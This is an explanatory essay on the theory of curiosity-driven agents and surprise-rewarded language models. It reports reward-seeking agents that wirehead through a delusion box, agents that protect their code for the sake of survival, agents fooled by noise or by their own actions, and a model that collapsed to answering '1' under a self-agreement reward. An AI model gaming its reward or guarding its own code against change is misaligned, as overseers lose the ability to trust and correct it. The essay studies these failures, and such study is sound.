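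The reward-seeker overwrites only its reward and can still see everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations and so blind themselves, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to human drug use.

### Why the knowledge-seeker looks outside

The *knowledge-seeking agent* in the same paper has the utility function

$$u(h)=-\rho(h).$$

The agent's utility rises as its history rules out more programs. It considers only its utility a fixed number of steps ahead, so it plans to know as much as possible by then.

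Suppose the agent has tested the box and ruled out every program that doesn't include one. Eight programs remain, each with a weight of 1/16. Each describes a different world around the same box, and one of those worlds is the real one. If the agent sets the box to show zeros, all eight programs predict zeros, because the agent's instructions determine what the box shows. Seeing zeros therefore rules out nothing, so the remaining weight stays at 1/2 and the utility is $-1/2$. If the agent leaves the box alone and each observation rules out half the remaining programs, the weight falls to 1/16 after three observations, and the utility rises to $-1/16$.

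In general, observations that the agent dictates can't reduce the remaining weight below the combined weight of all worlds with a box, while observations of the world can reduce it to the weight of the single true program. As long as the agent has something left to learn about the world, always using the box lowers its utility.

Ring and Orseau call this an argument, not a proof. It covers only an agent that already knows which world it is in when it chooses its actions, although its utility still depends on the weights of an observer who doesn't know. They expect an agent that has to learn about its world to end up behaving the same way. They also conclude only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*. It may try the box to see how it works, and once it has nothing left to learn, using the box is as good as any other action. An agent that needs only a few steps to learn everything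 could keep putting off learning, because its utility depends only on what it will know much later.

Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reward-seeker now behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival, because the box gives it the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code to keep exploring, but survival alone gives it no knowledge. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a surprise-seeking agent that gets 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. The box doesn't help this agent either, and staying intact doesn't guarantee that anything will surprise it.

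### Can knowledge be faked?

In the 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser asked why some agents would deceive themselves and the knowledge-seeker would not. Orseau answered that rewards are easy to fake, but "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent would already know whatever it put into the world, so it wouldn't gain new knowledge.

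He added that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proposed another way to avoid the box: calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In his example, the agent gets 1 whenever its action matches a hidden on-off variable, which it has to infer from two visible ones. The variables run through a fixed cycle, but at each step one of them has a 1% chance of flipping. An agent that covers the visible variables with the box misses the flips. The chance that no flip has occurred after 50 steps is $0.99^{50}\approx 61\%$, so the agent does better if it keeps looking. Hibbard notes that this incentive disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has learned how that world works.

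Noise is the more serious problem for Orseau's claim. He conceded in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds and might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which one could well call self-delusion. It might do this because it treats every random sequence as a fact about the world. For each possible sequence of static, there is a program with that sequence written into it. If each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, each pixel rules out about half of the remaining programs, and after ten pixels those left have about 1/1,000 of the original weight. The agent now knows which ten pixels appeared but is no better at predicting the eleventh.

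Noise also makes the delusion box attractive again. Hibbard (2014) points out that the knowledge-seeker may avoid the box if it can't generate all observations at random with equal probability. Ring and Orseau's box can't, because it runs an ordinary deterministic program. If it could generate random observations this way, the agent could have it produce noise, and $\rho(h)$ would fall faster than if the agent observed any real world.

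### Paying for information instead of surprise

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, answered the noise objection with a new agent. It considers worlds that are partly random, and its utility is the information gain, the drop in the entropy $H$ of its weights $w$:

$$u=H(w_{\text{before}})-H(w_{\text{after}})$$

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare this agent with an *entropy-seeking* agent, which is rewarded for surprisal and fails on noise in the same way as the 2011 agent. For a given course of action, let $o$ be a whole sequence of future observations, $\nu(o)$ its probability under hypothesis $\nu$, and $p(o)$ the agent's forecast, the weighted average over all hypotheses. The expected utilities are

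$$V_{\text{entropy}}=-\sum_o p(o)\log_2 p(o)$$

$$V_{\text{information}}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_o \nu(o)\log_2\frac{\nu(o)}{p(o)}.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the noise:

$$V_{\text{entropy}}-V_{\text{information}}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,H(\nu)$$

Here $H(\nu)$ is the entropy of the hypothesis's own predictions, which is zero if the hypothesis is deterministic. If all hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the static, then $\nu(o)=p(o)$, the logarithm is zero, and the information-seeker expects to learn nothing from watching it, whether it comes from a television or from a delusion box that tosses coins.

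The information-seeker's total expected reward is also limited if it starts with a finite number of hypotheses. With 100 equally likely ones, the limit is $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits, which is all the uncertainty it starts with. The entropy-seeker gets 10 bits at every step from a source that picks one of 1,024 symbols at random.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps. An agent whose only goal was to predict its future could jump into a trap where it sees the same thing whatever it does, because its predictions would then be perfect. The information-seeking agent gives such a jump no value.

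Aslanides demonstrated the difference in AIXIjs, a set of browser-based simulations. The world was a 10 by 10 grid of tiles with walls and one dispenser, which paid out with 75% probability whenever the agent stood on it. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", a tile next to the starting point gave random observations from a very large set. An agent rewarded for surprisal and an agent whose reward was the negative of each observation's probability both stopped exploring and watched the noise. The agent rewarded for information gain explored normally. Aslanides built the noisy tile to be more attractive than anything else in the grid, so the demonstration illustrates the theory more than it tests it. The information-seeker's hypotheses also seem to have agreed about the tile from the start, so the agent didn't have to learn that the tile was random.

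A comparison without the noisy tile is more informative. The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent visited in 200 steps, with the standard deviation over 50 runs.

| Utility | Agent knows there is exactly one dispenser | Agent judges every tile separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Minus the probability of the observation | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
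| Surprisal | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The information-seeker led with both models, probably because the unreliable dispenser is a small source of noise. It scored lower in the first column because its hypotheses left nothing to discover once it had found the only dispenser, and it then wandered at random. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that it learned less. What counts as knowledge for an agent depends on which questions its hypotheses leave open.

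Leike and Hutter found that an entropy-seeker can go wrong even without random observations. Some programs stop before they produce another observation, so the probabilities of the possible observations may add up to less than 1. In their example, the agent has two equally likely hypotheses and two actions. The first action shows 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, but in both cases only with a probability of 0.1. Otherwise the world ends. The second action shows 0 under both hypotheses with a probability of 0.5, and otherwise the world ends. Only the first action can reveal which hypothesis is true. Yet the entropy-seeker's values are

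$$-2\times 0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.432\qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5,$$

so it takes the second action, from which it can learn nothing. It has mistaken the chance that the world ends for something to find out. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem, because the first action is then worth 1 bit and the second nothing. Rewarding information gain also gives the right choice here, since the first action has a 10% chance of settling a question worth 1 bit and the second has none.

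### When the world can rewrite the agent's memory

Orseau's claim depends on the agent already knowing what it would put into the world, which requires memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider an agent whose memory is part of the world, so the world can change that memory. The agent doesn't suspect this and trusts the history it finds in its memory.

A suspicious agent could detect some forgeries. If it follows a fixed rule, it can check whether the actions in its memory are the ones it would have taken, and if they aren't, the memory is false. But Orseau and Ring prove that a history can pass this check after any number of changes. Suppose the world lets the agent act for ten steps, deletes the last five from its memory and alters the last observation that remains. The agent did take every action still in its memory, and none of them comes after the altered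 observation, so the memory passes the check. If the world keeps repeating this, after 1,000 steps it has tampered with the memory 100 times, and only about 500 steps remain. A knowledge-seeker in this world would learn some things twice and count them as new both times.

A trustworthy clock would expose the missing steps. To fool an agent that has one, a forged history must be the right length and include the actions the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that a prediction-seeker can be fooled this way without limit. If one world always shows 0 and another always shows 1, the agent's actions eventually become predictable in both. Once they are, a third world can swap the agent's memory between the two histories at every step, and each will look genuine. The same method works on a reward-seeker, because in some worlds it stops exploring and becomes predictable.

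They argue that a world can fool a knowledge-seeker that has a clock only finitely often. Suppose the world could always predict the agent's next action. There would then be two possible worlds that respond in the same way to the predicted actions but differently to some other action. The agent would never take that other action, so it would never find out which world it was in. This contradicts the convergence result in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) for an agent that aims to explore its world entirely. The world therefore can't keep predicting the agent's actions, and without the predictions it can't forge the history.

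Orseau and Ring admit a gap in this argument. A world might be able to turn a genuine history into a false one by a simple rule, such as swapping symbols, without predicting anything. "Finitely often" also sets no upper limit on the number of forgeries. The protection may not carry over to real agents. The knowledge-seeker is unpredictable partly because no computer can run it. If an agent follows a fixed rule and runs on an ordinary computer, a more powerful computer could simulate it and write a history to match. An agent that acted at random would be harder to predict, but it could no longer check its memory by asking what it would have done.

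Random actions have another advantage when the world wipes memories. Orseau and Ring describe a world that records the agent's second action and from then on rewards only a different one. Until the agent takes a different action, the world keeps resetting the agent's memory to what it was when it took the second action. An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation never gets the reward, but one that chooses between two actions at random gets it half the time.

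### When the agent could wipe its own memory

In all of these cases, the tampering comes from the environment. The result about forgeries does not cover an agent that *chooses* to lose its memory in order to learn the same things again.

Suppose an agent has learned 10 bits about a maze, and a button would erase them. An AIXI-type agent plans as if it will always remember its whole history. It expects to learn nothing new about the maze after pressing the button, so it has no reason to press it to relearn the maze. But it also doesn't foresee losing what it knows, and it may press the button to see what happens.

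Whether an agent that understood the button would press it depends on how its utility function counts knowledge. With Ring and Orseau's $-\rho(h)$, which depends on what the agent will know at one later time, forgetting can only lower its utility. If the agent instead adds up its Bayesian surprise, it can gain the 10 bits again after every press, unless its utility also subtracts what it forgets.

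Defining an agent that understands such a button is difficult. Orseau and Ring tried to design an agent that knows the world can change its memory, and ran into a regress. To evaluate an action, the agent has to simulate its later self, which won't know its own past and so has to consider every earlier state that could have led to its present memory. Each of those states raises the same problem. They suggest averaging over all possible sequences of past actions, but acknowledge there may be no single correct way to assign the probabilities.

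### When the claim holds

Orseau's claim holds for an agent that is rewarded for information gain, has a memory that neither it nor the world can alter, and can work out everything that follows from what it knows. Its hypotheses must also describe random events as random. An agent that shuffles a pack of 52 cards and looks at the order gets $\log_2(52!)\approx 226$ bits of information. It can earn reward for those bits every time it reshuffles the pack if its hypotheses describe each order as a fixed fact to be discovered, but it earns nothing if they all describe shuffling as random and agree on the probabilities.

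The agent must also not treat its own choices as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example with two boxes, one of which contains a prize. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is then uses this model to choose a box. In the expert's data, the opened box always contains the prize, so the model gives probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box the agent chooses. The agent's belief moves from 1/2 to 1, a Bayesian surprise of 1 bit, before it has observed anything. AIXI and the knowledge-seekers avoid this mistake because they treat actions as inputs to the world's program and change their weights only when an observation arrives.

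The true world also has to be among the hypotheses, and the initial weights must not be so lopsided that the agent never collects the evidence to correct them. Under these conditions, exploring for information can work very well in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that seeks reward but sometimes follows the most informative plan it can find. It eventually has little uncertainty about the result of any course of action.

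Computing power is the hardest condition to meet. Leike and Hutter prove that an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best knowledge-seeking policy if it runs long enough, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough. Even in Aslanides's small grids, the information-seeker's computing time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. Hou and colleagues describe information-gain methods as well founded in theory but computationally demanding and hard to scale to images. Practical agents therefore have to approximate, which means they no longer know everything that follows from what they have already seen. Data they wrote themselves, such as the output of their own encryption program, can then surprise them again.

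## How does confirming a bias come to look like learning?

Bayesian surprise measures how far an agent's beliefs have moved, whether or not they have moved towards the truth. An agent that becomes convinced of something false can therefore receive as much reward as one that makes a discovery. This can happen even without a delusion box, if the agent loses some of its evidence, counts some of it twice, or has no true hypothesis to choose from.

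### A fair coin with missing tails

Suppose a coin is fair, and an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, "fair" and "70% heads". The agent drops half of all tails from its records and doesn't correct for this. On average, four flips then leave two heads and one tail, so two thirds of the flips it keeps are heads.

By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds on "70% heads" by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In bits, a head adds 0.485 and a tail subtracts 0.737. The average kept flip adds

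$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.485)-\tfrac{1}{3}(0.737)\approx 0.078\text{ bits}$$

in favour of the false hypothesis. After 100 kept flips this comes to 7.8 bits, or odds of about 220 to 1. Between its first belief and its last, the agent has recorded about 0.96 bits of Bayesian surprise. The most it could have recorded is 1 bit, because it started with two equally likely answers. (Adding up the surprise flip by flip gives a different total, since the belief moves back and forth on the way.)

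If the agent keeps every flip, heads and tails are equally common, and the evidence favours "fair" by 0.126 bits per flip. The table uses average evidence to compare the two agents.

| After 100 recorded flips | Keeps every flip | Drops half the tails |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | 6,000 to 1 for "fair" | 220 to 1 for "70% heads" |
| Bayesian surprise, from first belief to last | 1.00 bits | 0.96 bits |
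| Average surprisal of the coin's actual flips, before and after | 1.03, then 1.00 | 1.03, then 1.12 |
| Average surprisal of the recorded flips, before and after | 1.03, then 1.00 | 0.93, then 0.92 |

The two agents earn almost the same reward, but the second has become worse at predicting the coin. Its forecast for heads began at 60%, the average of its two hypotheses, and ended near 70%. A reward for learning progress wouldn't expose the mistake either if the agent measured progress on its own records, because it does get slightly better at predicting those records.

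Individual runs vary a lot. After 100 kept flips, the second agent favours the false hypothesis in about nine runs out of ten.

An agent that knows about the missing tails can correct for them. Among recorded flips, the probability of heads is 2/3 if the coin is fair and 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15) ≈ 0.82 if it is biased. Using these probabilities, the same 100 records favour "fair" by about 1,200 to 1. The agent still has less information than if every tail had been recorded, but the missing tails no longer bias its conclusion.

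### Where the bias comes from

Someone else can also do the filtering. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer who wants to persuade a listener that a particular box contains a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can choose which facts to mention. Each fact is valid evidence, yet with enough facts to choose from, the arguer seems able to make the listener believe anything.

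The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* resolves this with the example of a coin biased two to one, towards either heads or tails. A truthful reporter sees ten flips and says that the 4th, 6th and 9th came up heads. If the reporter would have reported those three flips whatever the results, the listener can treat them as if they had seen the flips themselves, and the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. The listener therefore has to consider how the reporter chose which flips to mention, as well as the reported results.

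*Counting evidence twice* can confirm a bias even when no data are missing. Suppose a fair coin gives seven heads in ten flips, which happens about 12% of the time. For an agent choosing between "fair" and "70% heads", this is weak evidence for the bias, at odds of 2.3 to 1, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.11 bits. If the agent rereads the same ten flips ten times, treating them as new each time, the odds rise to about 3,700 to 1 and the surprise to almost 1 bit. An agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise would gain from this, since rereading a record may take less effort than flipping a coin.

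An agent can also go wrong with complete evidence and correct arithmetic if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose it considers only "60% heads" and "30% heads" for the fair coin. The evidence favours the first by 0.096 bits per flip because it is closer to the truth. After 100 flips, the odds are about 800 to 1, and the agent has recorded 0.99 bits of Bayesian surprise. Its forecast for heads has moved from 45% to 60%, which is twice as far from the true 50%.

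Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, in the long run, such an agent's beliefs settle on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, the least wrong one available. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* compares several ways of choosing the most informative measurement and warns that they all assume the set of hypotheses is correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

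*Choosing where to look* is different, because it does no harm if the agent allows for its choice. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$, given what it has seen so far. The agent has only its past to go on, so $P(a)$ is the same whichever hypothesis is true, and it cancels out of Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu\mid a,o)=\frac{w(\nu)\,P(a)\,\nu(o\mid a)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,P(a)\,\nu'(o\mid a)}=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(o\mid a)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,\nu'(o\mid a)}$$

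The missing tails don't cancel in this way, because a fair coin loses more of its flips than a biased one.

To account for its choice of action, the agent has to judge each observation in light of that action. Suppose it has a fair coin and one that lands heads 70% of the time, finds the second more interesting, and flips it 90 times out of 100. It will see about 68 heads. If it keeps a separate record for each coin, it will estimate both correctly, though with less certainty about the fair one. If it pools the flips, it will conclude that coins in general land heads about 68% of the time.

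### When a wrong model chooses the data

Choosing where to look becomes harmful when the agent's hypotheses are all wrong. Suppose the truth is the curve $y=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, but the agent assumes it is a straight line. Measurements at the two ends determine a line most precisely, so an agent that seeks information will measure there. It finds 0 at one end and 1 at the other and settles on $y=x$, which fits its data perfectly but is too high everywhere in between. Measurements spread evenly over the range would have led it to $y=x-\tfrac16$, whose average squared error is one sixth as large.

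Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested this in simulations. Two learners took measurements from a noisy quadratic curve. One chose each measurement for its expected information gain, and the other measured at random points. When both fitted a quadratic or a cubic curve, they ended up predicting equally well, and the information-seeker reached that accuracy sooner. When both fitted a straight line, the information-seeker ended up predicting worse than the random learner.

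Their formula for the expected gain shows why the information-seeker gets no warning:

$$IG(x)=\tfrac12\log\big(\sigma^2+\phi(x)^{\top}S\,\phi(x)\big)-\log\sigma$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is $(1,x)$ for a straight line, $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise the learner assumes, and $S$ describes its remaining uncertainty about the line. $S$ depends on where the learner has measured but not on what it found there. The expected gain is therefore the same whether the true relationship is straight or curved, and the learner could have calculated it without measuring anything.

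This independence from the results is specific to linear models, but the harm can occur in other models too. In another simulation, a learner offered simulated people gambles to estimate their taste for risk. It assumed that they followed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, but they actually followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. When the learner picked the most informative gambles from a list of 200, it predicted choices over the whole list less well than when it picked at random.

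Sloman and colleagues found that they could protect the learner by having it assume more noise than there really was. When it assumed ten times the actual noise, the harm in the straight-line case disappeared. The result was nearly as good when they repeated the test with the measurements that the overconfident learner had chosen, so almost all of the benefit came from more cautious predictions rather than better-placed measurements. The drawback is that the learner can conclude less from the same amount of data. They also suggest adding some exploratory measurements that the model wouldn't have chosen.

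*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's actions can keep a wrong model in place. The agent acts, adopts the least wrong model it can represent given the resulting data, and uses that model to choose its next action. If it chooses the same behaviour that produced the data, it has no reason to change. This idea comes from economics, where it is called a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent may also keep switching between actions and never settle.

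They apply the theory to language models and make the strong claim that failures such as flattery are mathematically rationalizable. The theorem that connects the theory to what a learner ends up doing comes from Esponda and Pouzo's work in economics. It covers a learner whose beliefs come to concentrate on the best-fitting models and whose actions become optimal given those beliefs, and it isn't obvious that a trained language model is such a learner.

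### When an agent takes its own action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, uses an example with two boxes to show how an agent can produce the evidence for its own mistake. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. The agent chooses using a model of the expert, but it doesn't know where the prize is. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and $a$ the number of the box opened.

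The model works well while the expert is choosing. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there:

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1$$

On the agent's turn, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the agent picks one at random. If the agent then puts its own choice into the same formula, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, although its real chance of finding the prize is still 1/2.

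Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize caused it, but nothing connects the agent's choice to the prize. Their repair is to treat the agent's action as an *intervention*, written $do(a)$. In the calculation, the agent replaces $P(a\mid\theta)$, the expert's probability of choosing $a$, with a probability that doesn't depend on $\theta$. This cancels out, so that

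$$P(\theta\mid do(a))=P(\theta)=\tfrac12,$$

and the predicted chance of a prize is also 1/2. Once the agent has opened the box, it can learn from what is inside. As they put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

In general, the agent should replace the first of these rules with the second:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

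$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

With the boxes, the delusion lasts only until the agent sees the frog, but it can last much longer when the results are noisy. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose the agent gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss is three times as likely if some other machine is the best, so the agent's belief in machine 3 should fall to about 8%. But if the agent also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, because an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds, and the belief rises to 33%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.07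 bits for the deluded update and 0.08 bits for the correct one, so a reward for belief movement is nearly the same for both.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays under each rule, with machine 1 as the best. Under the first rule, one agent chose machine 3 in 19 of its 20 plays, although it paid out only five times. Another chose machine 2 in 14 plays, and the third settled on machine 1. Agents that treated their actions as interventions tried more machines at first, and all three were mostly playing machine 1 by the end. Three runs can only illustrate the effect, which the doubled odds explain.

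The repair requires the agent to know what causes what. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the agent chose, the agent would be right to infer the prize's location from its choice. An agent can learn the correct rule if an expert watches it act and says at each step what the expert would have done. The designer then scores the agent on the probability it gave to the expert's action, not on the action it took. Ortega and colleagues leave open how an agent could learn the rule from recordings of an expert alone, because the recordings don't include what the expert would have done after the agent's mistakes.

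The delusion also requires that the expert knew something the agent can't see. If the boxes were transparent, the agent would learn nothing from its own choice, and both rules would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible in many practical tasks, because the observations reveal most of what matters, but serious where observations are ambiguous and the agent can't collect more, as can happen when a language model continues its own text.

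### Beliefs the agent never tests

A false belief can also survive because the agent never makes the observation that would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct an extreme case for AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker. For any policy $\pi$ that a computer could follow, however bad, they give AIXI a *dogmatic prior*. This is a set of initial weights under which any departure from $\pi$ very probably leads to "hell", a reward of zero forever.

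Let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of hypotheses and $\nu$ the hell hypothesis. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ makes exactly the same predictions as $\xi$. Leike and Hutter give $\nu$ and $\xi$ weights in the ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the agent is about 99% sure of hell.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects an average of 0.3 from following $\pi$. If it departs from $\pi$, it has only a 1% chance of avoiding hell, so departing is worth at most about 0.01 on average, and it follows $\pi$. Whatever it then observes is equally probable under both hypotheses, so its 99% belief that departing leads to hell never changes. It will depart from $\pi$ only if the reward it expects from following $\pi$ falls to about 0.01.

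A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than acting at random. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the reward is 1 for every bit predicted correctly. The prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, while random guessing would get half.

The agent still appears to be learning well, because AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the true value as it follows that policy. It learns about the parts of the world it sees but stays wrong about the parts it avoids, so its experience never contradicts its mistaken beliefs.

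Aslanides ran a small version of this in his grid world. An AIXI-type agent started in a corner and believed that the neighbouring squares were probably traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, but only 1 point per step by waiting. The agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation, although the grid contained no traps. Aslanides contrasts this agent with a Bayesian learner that only watches, which would eventually overcome such a bias because the evidence it receives doesn't depend on its actions.

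Requiring the prior to be simple doesn't rule out dogma, because what counts as simple depends on the programming language that defines the prior. Some agents are immune to dogma. An agent that cares only about its next reward will predict bits correctly, because it is so hedonistic that "no threat of hell can deter it", as Leike and Hutter write. An agent that looks further and further ahead also eventually finds the best policy in certain worlds where no mistake is permanent.

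Curiosity can help here, because an agent that is 99% sure hell exists still has about 0.08 bits to learn about whether it does. An agent that seeks only information would leave $\pi$ to find out. Leike and Hutter recommend adding exploration of this kind. But they point out that an agent that explores enough to escape every dogma must sometimes take actions it considers very likely to be disastrous, and some of those actions will be disastrous.

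### Can the agent notice its error from inside?

Bayesian surprise doesn't reveal the agent's mistake. The agent with the missing tails records 0.046 bits when it first sees a tail, but only 0.001 bits for another tail once it favours "70% heads" by 220 to 1. *Mutual Information Surprise* describes agents like this as "stubborn" and warns that they can overlook rare but meaningful anomalies. It mentions a measure called *confidence-corrected surprise*, which compares the agent's current belief with that of a naive learner with no previous experience. Because the reward is low, a false belief can't hold the agent's attention for long, unlike a noisy television, but the agent still holds that belief when it moves on to other questions.

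Surprisal is more useful for detecting a wrong model than as a reward. An agent that is sure of its model can calculate how much surprisal to expect and compare this with what it gets. The agent that has settled on "60% heads" for a fair coin expects 0.97 bits per flip and gets 1.03. After about 100 flips, chance is a doubtful explanation for the gap. The agent can then look for a better hypothesis, and if it considers that the coin might be fair, it can correct itself.

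*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies an agent that compares its current model with a rival as data comes in. The agent divides the probability of all the data so far under the rival model by the probability under its current one, and switches when this ratio, the *Bayes factor*, passes a fixed threshold. It can only switch to a model it is already considering, and it doesn't run experiments to find out which model is better.

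Neither check corrects the agent with the missing tails. After it settles on "70% heads", it expects 0.88 bits of surprisal per recorded flip and gets 0.92. It would take roughly 800 flips to distinguish that gap from chance. With a threshold of 100, the agent would need about 1,800 recorded flips to switch to the obvious rival, "two thirds heads", and it would still be wrong. Its expected and actual surprisal would then match. "The coin is fair and half the tails are missing" gives every record the same probability as "the coin gives two thirds heads and nothing is missing", so no number of recorded flips can tell them apart.

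The dogmatic agent is in the same position, since its two hypotheses agree about everything it will see while it follows $\pi$. To notice its error, each agent needs an observation on which its hypotheses disagree. The dogmatic agent can get one only by doing what it fears. The agent with the coin could number its flips as they happen and look for gaps in the record, or test its forecasts on flips that haven't passed through its memory. Either would work only if the fault that removed the tails doesn't also affect the numbering or the test, and the agent would first have to suspect that something is missing, which its rewards give it no reason to do.

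## What happens when language models are rewarded for surprise or for agreeing with themselves?

A system rewarded for finding surprising results has produced at least one finding that held up in a laboratory, and models rewarded for matching their own most common answer can improve at mathematics without seeing any solutions. But the surprise reward also goes to findings that earlier ones already implied, and the agreement reward can fail completely, as it did when one model ended up answering "1" to every problem.

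### How AutoDiscovery measures a change of belief

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for unexpected patterns in datasets without a research question from a human. A language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) proposes a hypothesis and a statistical analysis of existing data to test it, writes and runs the code, and interprets the output.

The reward is a version of Bayesian surprise. The program asks the model $n=30$ times whether the hypothesis is true, shows it the results, and asks another 30 times. If $k_1$ of the first answers and $k_2$ of the second are "true", the estimated beliefs before and after are

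$$\mu_{\text{before}}=\frac{1+k_1}{2+n},\qquad \mu_{\text{after}}=\frac{1+k_1+k_2}{2+2n}.$$

With 24 "true" answers before and 3 after, the belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45. The program counts a surprise whenever the belief crosses 0.5. (The developers call this a "surprisal", although it is a change of belief and not the logarithm of a probability.)

The search arranges hypotheses in a tree, in which the model invents each new hypothesis after seeing the ones above it on the same branch. To decide where to continue, the program gives each hypothesis $H$ the score

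$$\frac{\text{surprises at or below }H}{N(H)}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}},$$

where $N$ counts visits and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this method found 5–29% more surprises than other search strategies.

The original rule could count a small shift in belief near its threshold as a surprise and ignore a much larger one. A drop from 16 "true" answers to 14 moves the belief from 0.53 to exactly 0.50 and counts, while a drop from 30 to 1 moves it from 0.97 to 0.52 and doesn't. If the results were uninformative and the model answered "true" at random half the time before and after seeing them, the rule would still register a surprise about 35% of the time. In February 2026, the developers replaced the rule with a reward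 that grows with the size of the shift.

They also found that true-or-false answers distort estimates of a model's prior belief. A model that considers a hypothesis 75% likely may answer "true" nearly every time, so its belief is estimated at 0.97. The newer version uses five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored from 0 to 1. Thirty answers of "maybe true" give a belief of 0.73.

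How far a belief moves also depends on the weight the designer gives new evidence. GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan started at 0.96. After the researchers showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone implied a belief of 0.51, as if it had held no prior opinion. Using the formula to combine its answers from before and after gives 0.74. Users can now set the weight, so the same result can count as a large or a small surprise.

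### What the human judges were asked

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery identified as surprising also surprised people. Three raters, each with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field, judged each hypothesis. About 67% of these hypotheses surprised the raters. When the search instead maximised the model's own reports of surprise, interest or usefulness, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21% respectively.

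This is good evidence that a measured change of belief predicts human surprise better than asking the model whether it is surprised, but not that the findings are true. The raters marked on a slider how far they believed each hypothesis, and answered three more questions about whether it was useful or interesting. They typically spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, and none of the questions required them to check the analysis. A coding error that reversed a well-known relationship would probably have surprised them too.

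### Why a surprising finding may be false

The developers examined 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that about 98% could test the hypothesis they were meant to test, and that about 98% of the programs followed the plan. Simple coding errors therefore probably don't explain most findings on that dataset, although the developers warn that the model sometimes invents variables the data don't contain. But a correct analysis can still produce a striking result by chance, and a search for surprises will tend to select such results.

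Suppose a system tests 500 hypotheses and expects no effect in any of them. An effect is real in 50 cases, and the test detects 80% of these, or 40. In the other 450, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time, or about 22 times. More than a third of the surprising findings are then false. If only 10 effects are real, about three quarters of the surprising findings are false.

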